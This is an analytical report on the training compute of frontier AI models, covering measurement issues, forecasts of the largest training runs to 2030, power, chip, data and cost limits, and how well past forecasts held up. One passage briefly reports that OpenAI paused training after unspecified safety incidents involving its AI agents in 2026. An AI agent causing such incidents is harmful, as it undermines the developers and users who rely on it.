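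Training compute is harder to count when a model learns from synthetic data. If a large model writes the text that a smaller one learns from, the smaller model's total could include the compute used to write that text, and perhaps the compute used to train the large model. Epoch AI does not settle what to include. It faced a similar problem with DeepMind's Go-playing programs AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, which used most of their training compute to generate games to learn from. Including the two programs lowers Epoch AI's estimate of growth since 2018 from 4.2-fold to 3.3-fold a year, because they used so much compute for their time.

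A single run can also span several data centers. Amin Tootoonchian, OpenAI's chief system architect, said GPT-4.5 needed more compute than was available in one cluster, according to Lockwood's notes, *GPT 4.5*. Epoch AI's chip estimate for that run may therefore be too low if it relies too heavily on the Arizona site. Google also trained Gemini 2.5 Pro across multiple clusters, according to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits*. The largest run can therefore use more chips than the largest single site holds, or fewer if the site's owner divides them among many smaller jobs.

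## Forecasts of the largest training runs to 2030

Forecasts of the largest training run in 2030 range from about 10^29 FLOP to more than 10^30, which is 200 to several thousand times the compute used to train Grok 4. Forecasters extend the growth of past runs, add up the physical and financial resources that a larger run would need, or ask people for probabilities.

### Extending the trend

Epoch AI finds that training compute has grown fivefold a year since 2020, though fourfold growth fits the records at least as well. The next table projects both rates forward from Grok 4 (5 × 10^26 FLOP, July 2025).

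| Date | Fourfold growth (FLOP) | Fivefold growth (FLOP) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2027 | 8.0 × 10^27 | 1.3 × 10^28 | 1.6 |
| July 2028 | 3.2 × 10^28 | 6.3 × 10^28 | 2.0 |
| July 2029 | 1.3 × 10^29 | 3.1 × 10^29 | 2.4 |
| July 2030 | 5.1 × 10^29 | 1.6 × 10^30 | 3.1 |

The gap widens by 25% a year, so a disagreement that hardly matters in 2027 becomes a factor of three by 2030.

The forecast depends about as much on the starting point as on the growth rate. If OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra for 100 days at 16-bit precision, the run used about 8.6 × 10^26 FLOP. Extending the two growth rates from that figure in September 2026 gives 1.7 × 10^29 and 4.1 × 10^29 FLOP for July 2030, roughly a third and a quarter of the respective values in the table.

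A related method forecasts how many models will exceed a given size. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) first projects total AI compute, with median growth of 4.1-fold a year, and assumes that 30% of it will go to training released models in 2027 and 2028. It then divides this training compute among models of different sizes in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023, when models within a factor of ten of the year's largest typically used about 90%.

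| Training compute above | Models by end of 2027 (90% interval) | Models by end of 2028 (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | 117 (76–201) | 165 (103–306) |
| 10^26 FLOP | 47 (27–81) | 81 (45–148) |
| 10^27 FLOP | 10 (1–20) | 27 (9–56) |
| 10^28 FLOP | 0 (0–0) | 3 (0–8) |

The counts are more likely to be too low than too high, because the underlying database includes only notable models. They also don't equal the number of models that the EU will regulate, since some of the counted models will never be sold there.

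At both growth rates, the largest training run passes 10^28 FLOP during 2027, but Kumar and Manning's interval includes no model of that size until 2028. One likely reason is that they took GPT-4o, at 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, as the largest model of 2024, and only two months into 2025 Grok 3 had used about 12 times as much compute. Their intervals contained every actual count from 2020 to 2023, but this is a weak test because they had fitted their forecasting model to data from the same years.

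A threshold set relative to the largest training run would cover a much steadier number of models. Kumar and Manning expect 14 to 16 new models a year to use training compute within a factor of ten of the largest run, with intervals from about 6 to 35.

### How long a run can last

Part of the past growth came from longer runs, and this can't continue for long. A developer that wants the best possible model by a certain date gains training time by starting earlier, but has to start with older chips and methods. If chips and methods together improve by a factor of g each year, the best length in months is:

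best length = 12 ÷ ln(g)

Epoch AI estimates that training methods improve threefold a year and chips' performance per dollar 1.35-fold. Multiplying these rates gives a g of about 4, so the formula puts the best length for a training run at 8.6 months, the same as Epoch AI's median. Epoch AI's interval of 6.1 to 14.2 months is wide mainly because progress in methods is hard to measure. The best length would be 12 months if methods improved twofold a year, and under six months if they improved sixfold.

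Training runs have grown 1.4-fold longer each year, and Epoch AI expects them to reach the limit around May 2027, with an interval from August 2025 to September 2029. After that, unless developers added chips faster, annual growth in training compute would fall from fivefold to 3.6-fold, or from fourfold to 2.9-fold. If the slowdown began in May 2027, the forecasts for July 2030 would be 5.4 × 10^29 FLOP under the faster trend and 1.8 × 10^29 FLOP under the slower one, about a third of their values without the slowdown.

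### What the physical limits allow

Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030*, from 2024, concludes that a training run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP will probably be feasible by the end of the decade. Epoch AI estimated what would be technically possible and left open whether anyone would pay for it.

| Constraint | Available to one run by 2030 | Largest run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Power at one campus | 1–5 gigawatts | 10^28 to 3 × 10^29 |
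| Power across several sites | 2–45 gigawatts | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 |
| Chips | 20–400 million H100e | 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 |
| Data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 |
| Latency | up to about nine months of training | 3 × 10^30 to 10^32 |

#### Power

Epoch AI expected power to run short first. It started from Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which was trained on 16,000 H100s with a total demand of 27 megawatts, including cooling. A run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would be 5,000 times larger. Epoch AI assumed that chips would become four times as efficient, that 8-bit arithmetic would double their speed and that runs would last three times as long. Together these changes would cut the power needed from 5,000 times Llama's demand by a factor of 24, to about 6 gigawatts.

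Two of those inputs now look different. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* puts efficiency gains at roughly 40% a year, or 7.5-fold over six years, up from the 28% a year assumed in 2024. But SemiAnalysis found that 8-bit training on H100s was only 46% faster than 16-bit training. With both changes, the run needs about 4 gigawatts.

Epoch AI projected that the power capacity of American data centers would grow from 40 to 90 gigawatts by 2030, leaving 30 for AI after other uses, of which the largest training run could use about 8. That now seems cautious. Outside forecasts reported by Epoch AI put OpenAI and Anthropic at 5 to 6 gigawatts each by the end of 2026, and OpenAI internally forecasts a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts for 2027. Even if OpenAI reaches that level late, its whole fleet could pass 8 gigawatts well before 2030.

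The largest site under construction, Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin, should have 2.3 gigawatts of IT power in 2028, according to Epoch AI, or about 2.7 with cooling. A 4-gigawatt run at that time would therefore need at least two campuses. According to the 2024 study, connecting two sites through one network switch would limit a run to about 3 × 10^28 FLOP. With 8 to 32 switches for each pair of sites, and the faster switches expected by 2030, the limit would rise to at least 3 × 10^29 FLOP.

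Other forecasts of power are similar. Pilz and colleagues extended their trends for AI supercomputers and projected that the leading system in 2030 would need 9 gigawatts. If speed grows 2.5-fold a year from that of Colossus in March 2025, the system would perform about 2.5 × 10^22 operations per second at 16 bits. At 40% utilization for 8.6 months, it could do about 2.2 × 10^29 FLOP. The International AI Safety Report 2026, a government-backed assessment chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, gives a range of 4 to 16 gigawatts for the largest runs in 2030.

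#### Chips

The study's chip estimate depends on the supply of packaging and high-bandwidth memory, which Epoch AI thought would let chip production grow 30–100% a year. It also expected chips to become 44% faster each year, so the total computing power produced would grow 1.9- to 2.9-fold a year. Sales of computing power have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, so packaging and memory have expanded roughly as the study assumed.

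The assumption that one run could use 26% of the world's AI chips is much weaker. Epoch AI started from the estimated share of the largest owner, Google, and assumed that Google would use 80% of its chips for training. But many of Google's chips serve other purposes, and most research compute goes to experiments. Astra's run used about 250,000 H100e, or 0.8% of the roughly 31 million sold by mid-2026.

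A run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would need about 15 million H100e for 8.6 months. This assumes 40% utilization at 16 bits and a 46% gain in speed from 8-bit arithmetic, so each H100e would do about 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP over the run. Fifteen million H100e is half of the AI computing power sold by mid-2026, but at current growth it would be little more than 1% of the total in mid-2030.

#### Data

Epoch AI assumed "Chinchilla" scaling, a rule from DeepMind research that a model should train on about 20 tokens per parameter. Combined with the formula 6 × N × D, the rule gives:

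training compute ≈ 0.3 × (number of tokens)^2

A run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would therefore need about 820 trillion tokens. Epoch AI estimated that the indexed web held around 500 trillion tokens of unique text, enough for a run of 8 × 10^28 FLOP, and expected that amount to grow by half by 2030. Developers can reuse text several times, and images and video could triple the supply if models learn as much from them as from text. The range for data covers more than three orders of magnitude, largely because it is uncertain how much models learn from images and video.

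The range excludes synthetic data. Epoch AI guessed that generating enough good text for a larger model would take about as much compute as training it, doubling the total. Reinforcement learning relies less on human-written text, so the data limit matters less than it did in 2024. It could still matter for pretraining, because mixture-of-experts models train on more text with the same compute. If 100 tokens per active parameter were best, the run would need 1.8 quadrillion tokens.

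#### Latency

However many chips a developer has, some steps in training must happen one after another. The model processes a batch of tokens through every layer and back again before it adjusts its parameters and starts on the next batch, so:

shortest possible run = number of batches × number of layers × delay per layer

At 60 million tokens per batch, 820 trillion tokens make about 14 million batches. If the model had 600 layers and each took 400 microseconds per batch, the run would last at least 38 days. That is well within nine months, but larger runs have more batches and more layers, which raises the minimum duration.

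*Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training*, a 2024 study by Epoch AI, is less optimistic. It puts the latency wall at 2 × 10^31 FLOP but estimates that moving data between and within chips will limit runs above 2 × 10^28 FLOP, a size the fourfold trend reaches in early 2028. Larger batches could overcome this limit if models still learn efficiently from them. Hardware has also improved since the study, which assumed groups of eight closely connected GPUs, while Nvidia's current racks connect 72.

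#### Money

The 2024 study estimated that the necessary cluster would cost hundreds of billions of dollars. At Epoch AI's data center figure of $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, a cluster meeting the revised requirement of 4 gigawatts would cost about $130 billion. Each of the largest hyperscalers may spend more than that in a single year, and Amazon plans to spend $220 billion in 2026. The cluster would also be useful for other work after the run.

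### The run's share of the world's chips

Training compute can't grow fivefold a year forever if the computing power of chips sold grows only 2.5-fold a year. As long as runs keep getting longer, the extra time makes up some of the difference. Once they stop getting longer, the largest run's share of the world's chips has to double every year to sustain fivefold growth, or grow 1.6-fold a year to sustain fourfold growth.

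The next table shows the share each trend would require. The calculation starts from a world total of 31 million H100e in mid-2026 and assumes that this total grows 2.5-fold a year and that every run trains for 8.6 months in 8-bit precision.

| Release date | World total (H100e) | Share needed, fourfold growth | Share needed, fivefold growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2027 | 78 million | 0.8% | 1.2% |
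| July 2028 | 190 million | 1.3% | 2.5% |
| July 2029 | 480 million | 2.0% | 4.9% |
| July 2030 | 1.2 billion | 3.2% | 9.9% |

A developer has to start training months before release, when the world has fewer chips. The shares would be nearly twice as high if they were measured at the start of the run, unless the developer added chips during training.

How long this can continue depends on the largest share of the world's AI compute that one run could take. On the table's figures, the share would reach 26%, the limit assumed in the 2024 study, in late 2031 with fivefold growth and at the end of 2034 with fourfold growth. A lower limit seems more realistic. If a developer had a fifth of the world's AI compute and put a quarter of it into one run, that run would use 5% of the total. The share would reach 5% in July 2029 with fivefold growth and in mid-2031 with fourfold growth, or a year or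 more earlier if the chips must be in place when training starts.

If the largest run instead kept Astra's 0.8% share, it would reach about 1.3 × 10^29 FLOP in July 2030, so Epoch AI's 2024 conclusion could be nearly right even though one of its main assumptions was far too high. But the calculation is sensitive to chip sales. With twofold growth in the world total, the fivefold trend would require a 24% share in July 2030, and Astra's share would support a run of only about 5 × 10^28 FLOP.

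Epoch AI calculates that once the leading developers use most of the world's AI compute, keeping up fourfold growth would require AI capital expenditure to more than double every year. If that expenditure were $1 trillion in 2027, just doubling each year would bring it to $8 trillion in 2030, around 8% of today's world economic output. Epoch AI considers this feasible only if AI itself greatly speeds up economic growth.

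*Slowdown After 2028*, a forum essay, predicts a sharper change, with training compute growing three to four times more slowly after 2027–2029. If growth had been fivefold a year, it would fall to 1.5- to 1.7-fold. Better chips alone provide about 1.35-fold growth a year at constant spending, so the prediction implies that budgets would barely rise. The essay estimates that it would then take 20 to 25 years to match the scaling of the roughly six years after ChatGPT.

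### What known construction allows

For the next two years, forecasters can check the trends against data centers that already exist or are under construction. Colossus 2, with about 1.1 million H100e, could do roughly 1.2 × 10^28 FLOP between December 2026 and July 2027 if it were used for a single training run, which is about what the fivefold trend predicts. But Epoch AI lists three users for the site, SpaceXAI, Anthropic and the coding company Cursor, so it is unlikely to spend seven months on one model. A quarter of the site could do 2.9 × 10^27 FLOP over the same period, well below both trends.

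The largest training run as of mid-2027 therefore seems likely to use between 10^27 and 10^28 FLOP. A developer could exceed that by training across several sites, and the estimate leaves out training runs already under way, about which outsiders know very little.

Epoch AI's June 2026 projections listed much larger sites for the following winter:

| Site | Projected date | H100e | One 8.6-month run at 8 bits (FLOP) |
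|---|---|---|---|
| Goodnight (Google) | October 2027 | 2.0 million | 2.6 × 10^28 |
| QTS Cedar Rapids | November 2027 | 3.5 million | 4.6 × 10^28 |
| Hyperion (Meta) | January 2028 | 3.7 million | 4.8 × 10^28 |

If Hyperion opened on time and Meta devoted all of it to one model, the run would end in September 2028. Its training compute would be slightly above the fourfold trend and just over half of the fivefold trend. A four-month delay, typical for a site at this stage, would push the end to early 2029. The run would then fall below even the fourfold trend, which would have reached about 7 × 10^28 FLOP. To stay on either trend through 2028, developers will probably have to train across several campuses.

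Current construction is much less useful for forecasting 2030. Colossus 2 went from bare land to a gigawatt of power capacity in about 15 months, so the site of the largest run in 2030 may not have a building permit yet.

### What forecasters expect

The most relevant public forecasting question, from the American research organization RAND, is whether anyone will publish a model trained with at least 10^27 FLOP before 1 June 2027 (RAND Forecasting Initiative, *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model*, 2025). In the latest reading found, from mid-December 2025, the crowd gave an 81% chance for an American developer and 55% for a developer elsewhere (RAND Forecasting Initiative, *Forecasted Questions*).

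Those probabilities are almost a year old, and nobody can update them because the RAND Forecasting Initiative has closed and its questions remain only as an archive.

The American figure now looks too low as a forecast of what developers will do. Astra alone would have passed 10^27 FLOP if its run lasted 116 days at 16 bits, or 79 days at 8 bits, on the usual assumption about utilization. Such a run may be hard to confirm, because the question's rules rely on developers' statements or Epoch AI's estimates, and neither exists for the largest closed models of 2026.

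For developers elsewhere, 55% seems high. A 200-day run of that size at 8 bits would need about 100,000 H100e, around a tenth of what Chinese companies owned at the end of 2025. That is possible, but it would need more than the estimated capacity of Huawei's Horinger campus.

Expert panels have more often forecast spending than compute. *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* reports results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a 2022 forecasting contest. Its experts expected spending on the largest run to grow 5.7–19.5% a year from 2024 to 2050, and its "superforecasters", people with strong records in earlier contests, expected 6.4–11%. Epoch AI used 34–91%. The experts' median forecast for 2024 was $60 million, which would reach only about $175 million in 2030 even at 19.5% growth. Grok 4 cost an estimated $500 million in 2025, so the panel's forecasts are of little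 use for this decade.

### The case for a slowdown, and against it

Limited funding is the most general reason to expect slower growth. In June 2026 Epoch AI projected that the combined capital expenditure of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter. They would then have to borrow, sell shares or draw on savings to keep expanding. Lenders may be willing, but spending that grows about 70% a year would soon use up even large cash reserves if revenue lagged behind.

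Planned power also appears to fall short of the trend. The record for IT power at one site has doubled every ten months. At that rate, it would rise from about 1 gigawatt in November 2026 to 3.6 gigawatts by May 2028, but the largest site now under construction is due to have only 2.3 gigawatts. A developer could still start a bigger one, but it would need turbines and transformers, which suppliers have already sold years in advance.

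Developers can also choose to pause training. After safety incidents involving its agents, OpenAI paused part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks in August 2026, and in September it announced a broader pause in training its most capable models. Pauses of this length have little effect on long-range forecasts. If compute were growing fivefold a year and every later run came two months late, compute on a given date would be about a quarter lower. By 17 November Epoch AI had published tests of GPT-6.2 Astra, so OpenAI was at least still producing new models. A long pause agreed by several companies or imposed by governments would have a much larger effect, but none of the trend or resource models includes one.

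The evidence against an early slowdown mostly concerns spending that has already happened. *The Epoch Brief* (Epoch AI, 2026) reports that hyperscalers' capital expenditure has quadrupled since GPT-4's release, as Epoch AI had projected. Epoch AI also reports that Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023 and was spending at an annual rate of nearly $40 billion by the third quarter of 2026. With budgets this large, a developer could make its largest run several times larger just by moving chips from other work.

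That slack makes it unlikely that a lack of chips will suddenly stop growth before 2028, though a developer may prefer a smaller run, as OpenAI did with GPT-5. Fivefold growth a year until 2030 is harder to defend, because it would have to come from using much larger shares of the world's chips rather than from longer runs, just as hyperscalers start spending more than they earn from operations. If chip sales keep growing about 2.5-fold a year, a largest run of 1 to 5 × 10^29 FLOP in 2030 fits the chip supply and the revised power estimate better than the simple trend's 1.6 × 10^30 FLOP.

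## How well past forecasts of compute have held up

Recent one-year-ahead forecasts of chip totals were off by 30% or less. Forecasts of the largest training run have been off by anywhere from about 10% to a factor of 50,000, depending mostly on how far ahead they were made. These errors are approximate because the figures used to check the forecasts are also estimates.

### OpenAI's 3.4-month doubling

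OpenAI's 2018 analysis *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, better known as "AI and Compute", reported that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012. It starts with AlexNet, an image classifier trained on two GPUs in under a week, and ends with DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero of October 2017, which used 300,000 times as much compute. OpenAI's figures put AlexNet at about 5 × 10^17 FLOP, so AlphaGo Zero used about 1.5 × 10^23. The next table extends the trend from there.

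| Date | Extended trend (FLOP) | Largest known run (FLOP) | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2020 | 8 × 10^25 | GPT-3, 3 × 10^23 | 280 times too high |
| March 2023 | 8.5 × 10^28 | GPT-4, 2 × 10^25 | 4,000 times too high |
| July 2025 | 2.6 × 10^31 | Grok 4, 5 × 10^26 | 50,000 times too high |

OpenAI didn't predict a figure for any of these dates. It wrote that the trend could continue for "several more years" and that it would be a mistake to be confident it would end soon. But the trend had broken by 2020. In *AI and Compute*, Lohn and Musser (2022) estimated that one of the largest models of 2020 used 600,000 times as much compute as the well-known 2012 model, only twice the multiple OpenAI gave for 2017.

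Much of the early growth came from one-time changes. Most researchers used one to eight GPUs in 2012–2014, and the largest projects of the next two years used 10 to 100. OpenAI thought the hardware for the largest runs of 2018 had cost less than $10 million, so developers could still multiply their budgets many times over. It also argued that absolute limits were far away because the world spent $1 trillion a year on hardware. If the trend had continued, a training run would have cost $1 trillion by March 2024 at Grok 4's cost per operation.

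The slower trend that OpenAI found before 2012, a doubling every two years, would also have been a poor guide. Extending it from AlphaGo Zero to July 2025 gives a figure about 230 times too low.

Ryan Carey and Ben Garfinkel both doubted early on that the fast trend could be sustained, and *On AI and Compute*, a forum post, discusses their replies. Lohn and Musser wrote in January 2022 that such growth could not last long. The summary from their publisher, CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, adds that a slowdown "may have already begun", partly because training was expensive and AI chips were scarce. They were right that the 3.4-month doubling, which amounts to 11.5-fold growth a year, would not last. Growth from GPT-3 to Grok 4 averaged 4.3-fold a year. But compute still increased 1,700-fold between those two models, so a reader who took "slowdown" to mean that it would soon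 level off would have been wrong.

CSET's *Summary of Scaling AI* later reported that compute was growing more slowly in the early 2020s and that demand for the largest models seemed to be weakening. By current estimates, compute grew 4.4-fold a year from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and 4.0-fold a year from GPT-4 to Grok 4, so growth hardly slowed further. The claim about demand has held up better, since most leading models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its compute.

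### Spending on the largest run

Ajeya Cotra, then at the funder Open Philanthropy, forecast training budgets for her 2020 report on when AI might transform the economy. She assumed that the most expensive training run would cost $1 billion in 2025 and that this cost would then double every two years until 2040, according to Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*.

Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 cost $490 million to train. It gets this figure both by pricing 246 million H100-hours at rental rates and by adding the cost of electricity to the depreciation of purchased chips. Cotra's forecast, which was in 2020 dollars, was therefore about 2.0 times too high, or 2.5 times after adjusting for inflation.

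The error may be smaller, because the H100s would have had to run at 57% of their 16-bit peak to reach 5 × 10^26 FLOP in 246 million GPU-hours, and the usual range is 30–50%. At 40%, the run would have cost about $700 million, and Cotra's figure would be only 1.8 times too high after adjusting for inflation. Cotra also expected the most expensive run to be for an unreleased model, whose cost outsiders would be unlikely to know.

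Cotra's 2020 inputs were even more accurate in combination. She assumed that a dollar would buy 4 × 10^17 FLOP in 2025, so $1 billion would buy 4 × 10^26 FLOP, only 20% less than the estimate for Grok 4. This was partly luck, because her budget was too high and her price-performance was too low (Grok 4 got about 10^18 FLOP per dollar), and the two errors offset each other. Her 2022 revision made the forecast of compute worse. It raised price-performance to 3.8 × 10^18 FLOP per dollar, which with the same budget would imply a run 7.6 times as large as Grok 4's.

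Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (February 2026) also finds that Cotra's forecasts of spending and chip prices were close. It finds a much larger error in her assumption about algorithmic progress, the rate at which better methods reduce the compute needed for a given result. She expected improvement of about 30% a year, and the review puts the actual rate at 200%. Over five years, that difference compounds to a factor of about 65.

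Forecasters with a much shorter horizon did worse on spending. In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the superforecasters' median forecast for the cost of the most expensive training run by the end of 2024 was $35 million. That was 11 times too low if GPT-4.5 counts as a 2024 run, since the middle of Epoch AI's ranges implies it cost roughly $390 million, and still too low if it doesn't. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts Epoch AI's cost estimates and finds that the record has grown roughly tenfold since GPT-4, which would put GPT-4 at about $50 million. Hadshar notes that many of these forecasters estimated the current cost and multiplied it by a modest factor, while Cotra worked from what companies might be willing to pay.

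Cotra's forecast that training spending will double every two years after 2025 may turn out to be too low. That rate is 1.4-fold growth a year, while Epoch AI estimates that training costs have recently grown 3.5-fold a year.

### A disagreement from 2023

In a 2023 forum exchange, one participant started from GPT-4 and applied the growth rate Epoch AI then reported, 4.2-fold a year, to project a training run of 2.6 × 10^28 FLOP in 2027. He thought 10^29 FLOP was within reach by then if algorithmic improvements counted as extra compute. A more skeptical participant thought a run using 10^29 FLOP of physical compute was implausible within four years, even with a government-level budget. He said he wouldn't be very surprised if the 4.2-fold trend lasted four more years, but he expected it to slow before 2030, especially for the largest run.

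The participant started the trend of 4.2-fold growth per year in 2022, the year he gave for GPT-4's training run. This gives 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP for 2025, about three times the estimate for Grok 4. Starting from GPT-4's release in March 2023 instead gives 5.7 × 10^26 FLOP for July 2025, only 14% above that estimate. Most of the apparent error therefore comes from mixing a training date with a release date.

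The skeptic also pointed out that the record had grown only about 2.1-fold a year from 2017 to 2023. He didn't offer this as a forecast, but extending that rate to July 2025 would have given a figure about four times too low.

By September 2026 the 4.2-fold trend reached 3.0 × 10^27 FLOP. GPT-6 Astra's run used between 4 × 10^26 and 2.5 × 10^27, so the trend was 1.2 to 8 times too high if Astra was the largest run. An error of 1.2 times would be ordinary noise, but an error of 8 times would suggest that the slowdown had started. The skeptic was almost certainly right about 10^29, since even the top of Astra's range is one-fortieth of that, but his main forecast runs to 2030.

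### Chip totals and the largest site

In February 2025 Epoch AI reported that the computing power of all Nvidia chips in use was growing 2.3-fold a year. Its quarterly estimates, published in January 2026, add up to about 4.7 million H100e of Nvidia chips sold from 2022 to 2024. A reader who applied the 2.3-fold growth rate to that total would have forecast 10.8 million by the end of 2025. Epoch AI now estimates over 13 million, so the forecast would have been about 20% too low. A change of number format between the two estimates would hardly affect this comparison for Nvidia's chips.

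Morgan Stanley's early 2025 forecast of 1.1 to 1.4 million Trainium2 chips for that year was similarly close. Subtracting the roughly 300,000 chips that Epoch AI attributes to 2024 from Amazon's disclosed total leaves 1.1 million for 2025, which matches the low end of the forecast and makes the high end about 30% too high.

The year 2023 was much harder to predict. Nvidia's quarterly sales of computing power had barely grown during 2022, so a forecaster extending that trend would have underestimated sales at the end of 2023 by a factor of nearly six. A forecaster who then assumed sixfold growth again in 2024 would have overestimated sales at the end of that year by a factor of two.

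Forecasts for a single chip designer can also go wrong within months. Epoch AI found that the computing power of Broadcom's TPU shipments doubled from the second to the third quarter of 2026. If shipments had grown at the whole market's rate of 2.5 times a year, they would have risen only 26%, so a forecast based on that rate would have put third-quarter shipments about 40% too low.

The size of the largest site has also grown faster than its earlier trend implied. In April 2025, Pilz and colleagues found that it was doubling every nine months. Extending that trend from Colossus 1 in March 2025 gives about 930,000 H100e for November 2026. Epoch AI's site estimate for Colossus 2 is 1.1 million, but its trends page, updated on 5 November, gives 1.5 million. These figures are about 1.2 and 1.6 times the forecast, and they differ from each other by more than the lower one differs from the forecast.

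### Why the scores are uncertain

Almost every "actual" figure for training compute is an estimate, often based on other estimates. Epoch AI says its Grok 4 figure rests largely on vague public statements from xAI. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Epoch AI had to convert a comment that training cost "a few tens of millions of dollars" into a range of 1.1 × 10^25 to 1.0 × 10^26 FLOP. For Claude Opus 4, it relied on the probable size of an earlier, smaller model. With such uncertain figures, we can hardly tell whether a forecast for a training run was off by a factor of 1.1 or 2. An error of a factor of 50,000, however, is too large for this uncertainty to explain.

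Chip fleets are easier to estimate, but doing so still takes a lot of modeling. For example, Epoch AI has to infer the size of OpenAI's fleet from the power figures OpenAI has disclosed, and it calls many of its estimates for developers "substantially uncertain".

Revisions to estimates can change how accurate a forecast looks. In January 2026, Epoch AI estimated 2.5 million Trainium2s, which would have made a forecast of 1.4 million look badly wrong, but two months later it revised its estimate to 1.4 million. Estimates for much earlier years also differ between sources. Epoch AI's data, as quoted in the 2023 forum exchange, put the largest training run of 2017 at about 3 × 10^23 FLOP, twice what OpenAI's analysis implies for AlphaGo Zero.

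The choice of unit can also change which forecast was more accurate. Hadshar compared forecasts of chip price-performance with an Epoch AI estimate for chips and concluded that Cotra's 2022 figure would necessarily prove more accurate than the superforecasters' 7 × 10^17 FLOP per dollar. But measured by the cost of the Grok 4 training run, the superforecasters' figure was 1.5 times too low and Cotra's was 3.7 times too high. The superforecasters had answered a question about retail chip prices, so neither comparison is quite fair.

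Checking a scenario's forecasts also requires choosing a real company to compare with the fictional one. *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, follows a fictional developer called OpenBrain, which is building the biggest data centers in late 2025. Anthropic used the largest site at the end of that year, but OpenAI had about 1.5 times Anthropic's total computing power, according to Epoch AI's estimates. The choice between them could therefore change the measured forecast error by a factor of about 1.5.

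Closed models may make some forecasts impossible to score. Epoch AI projected in 2025 that there would be around 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027. That date is weeks away, but the count depends on public estimates of training compute, which are missing for the closed models of 2026. A low count could mean that developers trained fewer large models or that they disclosed less.

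### Did GPT-6 use more compute than GPT-4.5?

In September 2025, after concluding that GPT-5 had used less training compute than GPT-4.5, Epoch AI predicted that GPT-6 would probably use more than GPT-4.5. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra a year later and called its training run the company's largest so far.

If "largest" refers to compute, the prediction was correct. It could instead refer to the number of GPUs, but even then Astra's run is unlikely to have used less compute than GPT-4.5's. Astra's run used more than 100,000 GPUs, at least as many as Epoch AI's highest estimate for GPT-4.5, and each had about 2.5 times the peak speed of GPT-4.5's H100s. At equal utilization and in the same number format, Astra's run would have used less compute only if it had lasted less than 40% as long as GPT-4.5's.

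With 16-bit training at 40% utilization, Astra would have passed the bottom of GPT-4.5's estimated range in 14 days and the top in 65. At 25% utilization, it would have needed 104 days to pass the top. OpenAI hasn't said how long the run lasted, so the prediction isn't confirmed, but it would be unusual for a flagship model's run to be short enough to prove it wrong.

An informal, unconfirmed estimate is consistent with this. The forum post *Model Size Scaling in 2023-2031* puts the training compute of a leading 2026 model at 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP. It identifies the model as "probably" Anthropic's Mythos 5 and "possibly" also OpenAI's GPT-5.5. If GPT-5.5 did use that much and Astra's run was larger, Astra would have trained for at least 150 days on 100,000 GPUs at the same settings.

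The prediction was also fairly easy to meet. Astra came out 19 months after GPT-4.5, and at fourfold to fivefold growth a year, training compute would have risen 9- to 13-fold in that time. Exceeding GPT-4.5's compute would show that OpenAI had gone back to larger runs after GPT-5, but not that its training compute was still on trend. A published run length and number format would show whether the prediction was right and considerably narrow the estimate of growth.

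### Errors by quantity and horizon

The table leaves out GPT-6 because the evidence shows whether the forecast was too high or too low, but not by how much. "Reconstructed" forecasts either apply a published trend to a date that its authors didn't choose or assume that the previous trend would continue.

| Quantity | Horizon | Forecasts scored | Error factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip totals for 2025 | about 1 year | Morgan Stanley; one reconstructed from Epoch AI | 1.0 to 1.3 |
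| Nvidia's quarterly sales, late 2023 and late 2024 | 1 year | two reconstructed | 6 and 2 |
| Capacity of four large sites | up to 5 months | Epoch AI's June 2026 projections | 1.2 to 1.3 combined; 1.9 for the worst |
| Largest single site | 20 months | one reconstructed from Pilz and colleagues | 1.2 to 1.6 |
| Cost of the largest run | 2 to 5 years | superforecasters; Cotra | 1.4 to 11; 1.4 to 2.5 |
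| Compute of the largest run | 2 to 3.5 years | the 4.2-fold trend at two dates | 1.1; 1.2 to 8 |
| Compute of the largest run | 5 to 8 years | OpenAI's trend at two dates | 4,000 to 50,000 |

Chip totals have probably been steadier recently because buyers and suppliers commit early. Nvidia signs multi-year contracts for memory, and the number of chips it can sell next year depends on factory capacity that its suppliers are already building. If one data center opens late, its chips can often go to another. Price-performance still adds some unpredictability. Epoch AI finds that it barely improved until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as Blackwell came to account for most new spending, so a forecaster could predict the budget correctly and still misjudge the computing power.

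One missing part can delay an entire site, as Meta's unfinished power plants did at Prometheus. Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt-scale data center takes about 2.1 years to build, so most of the sites that will open within a year are already under construction. Because that construction is visible, forecasters can identify the sites in advance even when they get the opening month wrong.

The size of the largest training run cannot be forecast from a comparable pipeline, because a company that already has the chips can decide how many to use and for how long. Extending OpenAI's earlier 100-fold jumps in training compute would have put GPT-5 at 2 × 10^27 FLOP. That would have been 3.6 times too high even if GPT-5 had used as much compute as the top of GPT-4.5's range.

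Developers have good reasons to hold back from large training runs. Sholto Douglas, an Anthropic researcher quoted by Transformer, says a developer wants to be sure its methods are right before committing to one. xAI pretrained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, but it wasn't markedly better than smaller competitors, which may have discouraged other developers.

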